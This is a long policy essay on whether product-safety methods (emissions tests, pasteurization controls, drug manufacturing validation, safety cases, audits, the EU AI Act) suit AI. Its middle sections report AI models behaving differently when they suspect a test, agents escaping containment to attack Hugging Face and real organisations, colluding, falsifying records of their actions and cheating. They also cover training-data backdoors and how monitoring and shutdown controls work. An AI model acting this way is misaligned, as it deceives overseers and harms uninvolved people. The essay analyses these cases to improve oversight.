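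Korzekwa thinks product-style rules may well belong in an effective system alongside other measures, especially early on, though he says he is no expert on real product regulation. In early 2023 he had to rely mostly on small experiments and theoretical arguments. There is now much better evidence about both assumptions.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen diesel cars are the nearest ordinary example of products that behaved differently under test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed the standard laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

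For more than a year after the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. In September 2015 it admitted that software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The researchers could expose the difference because they were able to measure the same gas on the road as in the laboratory, and the cars could not detect the road measurements.

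Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that cheated the test. Investigators could find it in the software, prosecutors could charge the people responsible, and the fines gave other manufacturers a reason not to try the same thing. A learned system might acquire a similar rule without anyone choosing it, as Ofria's organisms did. Investigators would have no line of code to find, and the developer might be as surprised as the regulator. Outside testers are a good safeguard against a dishonest maker, but they help less here because they have to test the same model. An honest developer, however, will help look for the problem.

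### How often models suspect a test

Language models often remark, while working on a task, that it looks like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

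Other figures are lower partly because they measure different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the institute's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and mentioned them in 11 per cent of interactions. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that awareness was falling.

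The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

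The figure of 96 per cent does not show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, or whether the suspicion changes what it does. Both matter a great deal. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

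If the model suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, its rate of misbehaviour in use will be about 9.6 per cent, seven times what the testers found. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of real tasks, the rate will be 1.9 per cent, and the test was a fairly good guide. The researcher Ivanov similarly argues that a model which expects tests all the time is acceptable, as long as it can't tell them from real use. If the model acts the same way whatever it suspects, it does no harm that it suspected a test in 96 per cent of the testers' tasks.

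Testers can't easily avoid the problem by looking only at the trials in which the model didn't suspect a test. In 1,000 trials there would be about 40 of these, and even if the model passed all 40, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. In some of the 40, the model might also have suspected a test without mentioning it, as Opus 4.6 apparently often did.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

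Some experiments have found that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested, an effect that Volkswagen's engineers built into its cars deliberately. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so it only weakly suggests that newer models respond more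 to such cues.

AI models can also behave worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this in all six models they studied, based on how the models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that wrongly guesses what its testers want can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

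Awareness of a test doesn't always change behavior, and when it does, the behavior can get better or worse, so a tester can't correct for it just by adding a safety margin. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is the right check, equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on the road, but it requires records of real use, which outside testers rarely have.

### Tests that resemble real use

The European Union responded to the Volkswagen scandal by requiring new car models to pass a test on ordinary roads from 2017. AI developers can similarly test models under realistic conditions. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that starts with real conversations from a recent model, with identifying details removed. The new model replies in place of the old one, and researchers check what it writes. Because real users wrote the requests, they should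 contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario would.

This method suits chatbots better than agents, since an agent's actions change what it encounters next and an old record can't show what would have happened. It also favours companies that already have many users. OpenAI tested whether public data could serve instead. It had five of its models answer about 100,000 published conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with its estimates for real use. If this works, outsiders could run such tests too, but OpenAI warns that older conversations may miss today's failures because people now use AI differently.

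### Harm during testing

An incident in the summer of 2026 bore out Korzekwa's second claim, that AI can hurt outsiders before anyone releases it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face. Two employees of METR and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

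The agents also interfered with the test. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, ran cleaner during tests but did not falsify the instruments' readings.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. It adds that agents had already gained unauthorized internet access in May, during training. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered this model. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp concludes from the attack that governments should not make release depend on passing a test.

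OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September 9, Anthropic had reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly and left them connected. Anthropic initially found six such runs among 141,006. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusion.

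In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided this was too generous, because the models tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Those percentages are probably too high, as Anthropic says, because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, evaluation awareness here posed the opposite danger to Volkswagen's, since a model that mistakes the real world for a test may behave worse in it.

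The British institute had an accident of its own in July. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise, though no real harm resulted. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorized actions affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Mythos 5 already had customers by then, so the incident happened in a laboratory but not strictly before sale. Still, it shows that moving tests from the developer to an independent body, even one Brad Smith considers the best in the world, does not remove the danger.

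The institute's researchers later studied the model in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible, and it means that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

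These incidents support Korzekwa's claim about when harm occurs, but only part of his argument about what causes it. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, and nothing like the catastrophe he feared happened.

### Rules for the laboratory and the factory

Some ordinary products are dangerous long before anyone buys them, though Korzekwa's contrast between AI and most other technologies is fair for products such as washing machines. In 2019, an animal vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its exhaust and infected more than 10,000 people. In 1917, a TNT factory in a crowded part of London exploded and killed 73 people.

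Governments directly regulate work that can do harm before a product is sold. Factories that grow dangerous microbes have to filter their air and treat their waste. Explosives laws set a minimum distance between a store and the nearest houses, which increases with the amount stored. American aviation rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. None of these rules depends on the product working properly. The British institute now applies the same principle to AI, saying that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

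Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closest to a set of laboratory rules for AI. After the incidents, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, as well as some of its riskier training. It now asks outside testers to commit to several precautions before running such tests. They should normally cut off internet access and check that it is off each time. A monitor should watch the model and stop it if it goes beyond the exercise. Testers should tell the model what it must not do, rather than tell it that it can't, because if that is false the model may mistake real systems for simulated ones. They should also make sure the task can be solved. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the Hugging Face incident came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

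These are good rules, but Anthropic wrote them for itself and its partners, whereas the law limits how much explosive a factory can store near houses. AI is also harder to contain than explosives. A safe distance from explosives can be calculated, but a sealed computer is only as secure as its least secure software, and the models are tested in one because they may be good at finding flaws that would let them out.

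Containment also makes tests less realistic. A network with no outside connection, full of invented companies, gives a model plenty of evidence that it is in a test. Connecting the network to real websites removes some of that evidence but lets the model reach real people. Test pilots face less of a trade-off, because the air over an empty desert is much the same as over a city.

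## Checking how a product is made and following it after sale

When tests of a finished product come too late or miss too many faults, a manufacturer can check the process that makes it. Dairies have little choice but to do this, because a laboratory needs about two days to grow and count the bacteria in a milk sample, and by then the carton may be in a customer's fridge.

### Pasteurization

Much of the food industry uses hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises American food regulators, defines a critical control point as a step where control is possible and is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The committee considers bacterial tests too slow for monitoring such a step, so it prefers physical and chemical measurements there and uses bacterial tests to check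 that the whole system works.

In a dairy that heats milk in a continuous flow, the method's seven parts look like this:

1. The hazard is bacteria in raw milk, such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*.
2. The critical control point is the heating step, because no later step kills them.
3. The critical limit is a temperature of at least 72°C for at least 15 seconds.
4. For monitoring, a thermometer measures the milk as it leaves a pipe called the holding tube, and a recorder plots the temperature. The pump's speed and the size of the tube determine how long the milk stays hot.
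5. The corrective action is automatic. If the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back to the raw milk tank, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services.
6. For verification, inspectors compare the dairy's thermometer with an accurate one. A difference of more than a quarter of a degree means that it needs adjusting.
7. The dairy keeps the temperature charts, so inspectors can see what happened on days when they didn't visit.

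All this depends on knowing how heat kills bacteria. Suppose that 72°C kills nine-tenths of some species every 3 seconds. The share that survives 15 seconds is then

(1/10)⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Microbiologists also know how much longer milk must be heated at a lower temperature to kill the same bacteria. Dairies can heat it to 72°C for 15 seconds or to 63°C for 30 minutes. An inspector can therefore use a temperature chart to estimate whether the bacteria were killed, without counting them.

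The closest AI counterpart is monitoring a model during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that examines a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors.

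A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident that soon tested this system. On September 20, an agent in a training exercise exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the exercise ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. That seems much longer than the August rule allowed, whereas a dairy's valve works without waiting for people to decide. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops training automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

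This treatment suits an internet connection because it is clear whether a model has reached the internet. Developers have no such limit for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as they intend. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, but it did not publish what measurement would be enough. Its records are also less secure than a dairy's temperature charts because AI agents can tamper with records of their own actions. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of theirs.

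### Drug manufacturing

Jeffrey Depp, who writes for the Committee for Justice, a Washington policy group, borrows a principle from the FDA's guidance on making drugs: quality cannot be tested into a product and must be built in. Testing a sample will often miss a rare defect. Suppose one vial in 1,000 in a batch of injections is contaminated. A laboratory that opens 20 vials has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding a contaminated one. Opened vials can't be sold, so the manufacturer can't test them all.

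The FDA's 2011 guidance divides the validation of a manufacturing process into three stages. A company that makes tablets by mixing a powerful drug into a harmless powder would start with process design, in which its chemists work out which conditions matter. They might find that the drug spreads evenly if the powder is dry and the machine mixes it for 20 minutes. In the second stage, process qualification, the company shows that the factory's full-sized equipment gives the same result. The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the company sells the tablets. If a new supplier's powder has finer grains, measurements during production should reveal the change before patients get tablets of uneven strength.

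An AI developer can check its training data as a drug company checks its ingredients, and record which data and which version of the training program produced each model. But it can't rely on checking only a sample of the data. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden fault that made them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the planted text made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the documents were of average length, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding a planted one. Developers need automatic filters that examine all the data, just as dairies test every tanker of raw milk for drug residues.

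### Inspecting a building before the concrete goes in

Before a builder pours a foundation, an inspector measures the trench and checks the size and spacing of the steel reinforcing bars. The inspector returns once the frame, pipes and wiring are in place, but before plasterboard hides them. The builder needs approval to go on to each stage, and may have to break open work that was covered too early.

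AI companies have started to use similar stopping points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that leading developers' policies call for evaluations during training, before release and after release, and set conditions for halting. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability may not be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, while one that reaches the "Critical" level needs such safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

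OpenAI also reviews a model before its own staff may use it outside the isolated research environment. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. In the review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it would have behaved.

AI developers have one advantage over builders because they can save a copy of a model at each stage of training and examine it later. Once the concrete is poured, inspecting the steel bars inside requires drilling. But a building inspector works from approved drawings and answers to the city. OpenAI's safety review has no equivalent of those drawings, and its internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

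### Which training steps lead to safe behaviour

Staged inspections are useful in construction because engineers know what happens to a foundation with too few reinforcing bars. Researchers know some comparable facts about training AI models. The best established is that a model has trouble learning what its training data leave out. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on the subject after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about it. They did no worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

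The effect of data on character is much harder to predict. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, this effect disappeared. An inspector who checked only the code would have found no difference between the two datasets.

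Developers also know that rewarding a model for pleasing users can make it flatter them, but OpenAI still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Even repeating the same process can give a different result, as it did with the three Greek-language models.

Developers often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size or what else will change. A food producer in the same position would know that heat kills bacteria, but not how much heat is needed or whether it might make the surviving bacteria more dangerous. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI acknowledged in a November 2026 account of its safety measures that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm. The company therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training.

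### Safety cases

Engineers of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft often have to combine evidence about a design, its manufacture and its operation. They set this evidence out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues define the three parts of one common format. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes a fact, as a test result does, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

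A software firm might write a small safety case for its coding agent:

- Claim: while working on the firm's test server, the agent cannot delete the customer database.
- Argument: deleting the database requires a password and a network connection, and the agent has neither.
- Evidence: the agent's list of permissions, a map of the network, and a report by specialists who spent a week trying to reach the database from the test server.

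A reviewer can now challenge a particular step, for example by asking what happens if an employee leaves the password in a file that the agent can read. The firm would have to search the server for passwords and add the result to its evidence. It would find it far harder to support the claim that the agent never writes code with a security hole, because the only evidence would be a sample of the agent's past work.

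Lee and colleagues give several reasons why traditional safety cases do not transfer directly to AI. A traditional case starts from a precise specification and a systematic list of the ways each part can fail. Engineers divide the main claim into claims about components, and the finished case stays largely valid until the design changes. An AI developer, by contrast, discovers a model's abilities after training it and can't trace its behaviour to separate components. A clinic that rents a model may not even know when the developer has changed it. Lee and colleagues therefore expect AI safety cases to depend more on how a system behaves than on how it was designed, and to change as new evidence arrives.

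The idea of safety cases has begun to spread from research into company policy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies produce and share them, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate about frontier AI as nascent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, requires a safety review of both the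 model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

People can also write a detailed safety case without thinking hard about the dangers. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that wants to release a model soon has at least as strong a reason to assume the model is safe, and its reviewers know less about what can go wrong than aircraft engineers, who had decades of experience with fuel leaks and hot pipes.

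### Four levels of audit

An outside auditor can check whether a safety case is true, but the thoroughness of the check depends on the auditor's time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
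| AAL-2, moderate | Months; training logs, safety cases, staff interviews, partial access to models' internals | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
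| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Such an audit would probably have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars, since it is meant to catch errors, not fraud. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, which would rule out the arrangement in the White House accord. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

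Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from a secure environment on the company's premises. The pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it.

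The rule about certificates lapsing applies at every level, so a finding is valid only while its assumptions hold. On August 7, 2026, for instance, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If an auditor had approved the company's safeguards on the assumption that no model was that capable, the approval should have lapsed the same day, even though nobody had changed the safeguards. Aviation has a comparable rule, under which a certified organization must apply to amend its certificate if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

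A lapse is only useful if someone notices the change, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell their auditors about planned changes, in addition to using monitoring software. They also warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. Continuous monitoring increases that risk in one way, because a dashboard of passed checks looks reassuring even if nobody has asked whether the checks measure the right things.

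### Incident reports

Monitoring continues after release, when far more people use a model, including in ways its developer never tried. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for hacking, work on biological weapons and misbehaviour by the models. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which makes it harder to hide a project by splitting it across accounts.

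OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even if nobody was hurt. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This is a sensible procedure, but an appliance maker that learns of a dangerous defect must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission even if an internal committee objects. Many AI failures will also go unreported because nobody recognizes them. A patient who gets worse after following bad advice from an AI may blame the illness, which makes the failure harder to notice than a washing machine losing its top.

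Finding the cause of a reported incident can be expensive. Depp recounts that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of donated access to AI models. They went through about 1,300 long transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that were sometimes unreliable. They couldn't directly examine the main model involved, and parts of the record were missing. The investigation cost about as much as an AAL-1 audit, and its findings were still preliminary.

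### Recalling cars, hosted models and published parameters

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the government within five working days. It then writes to the owners, whom it can find through state registration records, and generally repairs the cars for free. The process is slow and some owners never bring their cars in, but it reduces the number of defective cars on the road.

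A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can act much faster. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and users didn't have to do anything. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order in June 2026. It is as if a carmaker could repair or stop every car at once from its headquarters. Shutting off a model for everyone has its own dangers, because a hospital or power company may depend on it, and an older replacement may have different faults. Withdrawing a model also doesn't affect the code it has already written, which may be running in thousands of other products.

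A developer can't do much to recall a faulty model once it has published the model's parameters. It can take down the download page, warn users and offer a better version, and large companies that run the model for others may agree to switch. But anyone who has a copy can keep using it and pass it on, and criminals who value the model because of its fault have the least reason to give it up. There is also no register of who has copies.

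Developers who plan to publish a model's parameters therefore have the strongest reason to check how they make it. They can first offer the model as a hosted service for some months, while they can still withdraw it. They can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Unlike a monitor on the company's computers, this safeguard is part of every copy, though a determined user can train the missing knowledge back in.

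### Depp's case against licences

Depp argues that continuous checking should replace government permission rather than add to it, because no finite set of tests can show how a model will behave with every user and tool. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that much of the knowledge regulators would need doesn't exist yet, because people discover it by using AI and trying rival safeguards. He also argues that licensing would turn today's best practice into law and protect large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue.

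Instead of a licence, Depp wants each company to write a safety case (he calls it an assurance case) that customers, auditors and insurers can challenge. The company would keep records, give agents only the permissions they need and repeat its tests after important changes. Government would enforce contracts and general law and could demand evidence about the systems it buys, but it would not decide which general-purpose models may be sold.

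Depp is right that a single test before release is weak evidence about a product that keeps changing. But quality assurance in drug manufacturing, his main example, isn't voluntary. He acknowledges that the FDA's manufacturing rules are a legally enforceable minimum, with only some of the more sophisticated methods optional. American law treats a drug made in breach of those rules as adulterated even if nobody finds a defect in the drug itself. Drug companies build quality into their manufacturing partly because the FDA can inspect it.

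Depp's alternative also depends on customers asking for a safety case. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. Depp would still let the victim sue, but a lawsuit after the damage would not have put a monitor in the laboratory beforehand.

Governments can make process checks compulsory without approving each product. Since 1997, the FDA has required companies that process fish to identify their hazards, set critical limits where needed and keep records, but no official has to approve a new brand of fish fingers before it goes on sale. A similar law for AI could require monitoring during training and a safety case before internal use, but let the company decide whether to release the model. This would avoid much of the delay that Depp fears, though large companies could still comply more easily than small ones.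 In September 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. Depp would probably see this as a large company seeking protection from competitors.

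## AI under product-safety and product-liability law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats certain AI systems as products. It makes process checks compulsory for these systems and usually lets the company decide whether to release them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that the Act builds on the New Legislative Framework, a template behind EU laws on toys, lifts and many other goods.

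### How the AI Act borrows from product law

A law based on this template sets essential requirements, which state in general terms what a product must achieve. European standards bodies turn these requirements into measurements and limits in documents called harmonised standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but the law presumes that a product that meets them also meets the requirements they cover.

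The product then undergoes a conformity assessment. The manufacturer sometimes does this alone and sometimes needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national government has approved. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it complies with EU law. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and order the manufacturer to withdraw it.

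The AI Act applies this procedure only to "high-risk" systems. It bans a few uses of AI outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It imposes few or no requirements on most other AI, such as spam filters. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under certain other EU laws, or is itself such a product. It is also normally high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

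### A tool for screening job applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Filtering job applications is on the list, so once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to do the following:

1. It classifies the tool. Software that only put CVs into a common format might escape as a "narrow procedural task", but a tool that ranks people by their personal characteristics does not.
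2. It builds the tool to meet the essential requirements. These include managing foreseeable risks, using suitable training data, keeping logs, letting a person oversee the tool, and reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
3. It sets up a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data.
4. It assesses its own work. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, the company checks its quality management system against the Act and examines its own technical documentation to see whether the tool complies. It also checks that the documentation matches how it developed the tool and how it will monitor it.
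5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.
6. After the sale, it monitors the tool and reports serious incidents. If it substantially modifies the tool, it repeats the assessment.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before an employer uses it. The CE marking therefore gives the employer about as much assurance as an American lawn-mower maker's certificate for its own product. A national authority can demand the documentation later, but only if it picks this tool from all those on the market.

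### How much outside assessment the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes the same self-assessment for seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), a provider may still assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. Until those standards exist, the provider must use a notified body, so finishing them would reduce outside assessment.

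The European Commission's *Recital 125* gives the legislators' reasons for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They thought it was important for such complex systems, but professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and the risks of AI were different. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The limit is a reasonable response to a shortage of competent assessors, though it gives assessors little reason to enter the field.

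AI in regulated products gets more scrutiny. The clinic's medical adviser would probably count as a medical device that needs a notified body, so its patients would have a protection that job applicants lack. But the Act relies on older laws, mostly written without AI in mind, to decide which products need outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that putting a learned system into a product can make it more dangerous without moving it into a higher class. They also found that most custom-made medical devices don't need outside assessment under the medical device rules, even when a fault could kill someone. The high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to AI in those devices.

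Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of outside assessors, so they might be expected to favour more outside assessment. But the gaps they describe do exist in the law. They also argue that a single inspection of a learned system is inconclusive, and that assessors should examine the company's management as well as the system and keep checking both. Self-assessment under the Act doesn't require continuing outside surveillance.

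### Late standards and later deadlines

No seller of job-screening tools has to follow these steps yet. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment adopted that July, cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for delay. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

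If the company has lawfully sold even one copy of its screening tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption makes sense for lifts, whose designs may stay the same for years. A software company that often replaces its model should lose the exemption quickly, but it has an incentive to describe each replacement as minor.

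The amendment did fix one problem. Before its adoption, Jacobs and colleagues warned that the draft would let some assessors of regulated products examine a company's management without testing the AI itself. The final version requires these assessors to evaluate the quality management system and keeps the provisions on technical documentation and tests.

### General-purpose models

The screening tool may run on another company's general-purpose model, whose provider has separate duties that began to apply in August 2025. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.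 The model needs no CE marking, notified-body assessment or government permission before release.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign the voluntary code must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. A company can use an approved code to show that it complies with the law, but following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does.

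The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. The 2026 amendment also put it in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to give them access to the system. These powers are much closer to a dairy inspector's than anything in the job-screening procedure is, but the law does not say how often officials must visit.

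### Whether product law suits fundamental rights

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and an AI tool shortlists 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The women's success rate is three-quarters of the men's. American guidelines adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, but the AI Act sets no number. Under European equality law, a court would ask whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether its method was appropriate and necessary. The answer might differ between a warehouse and a law firm using the same tool.

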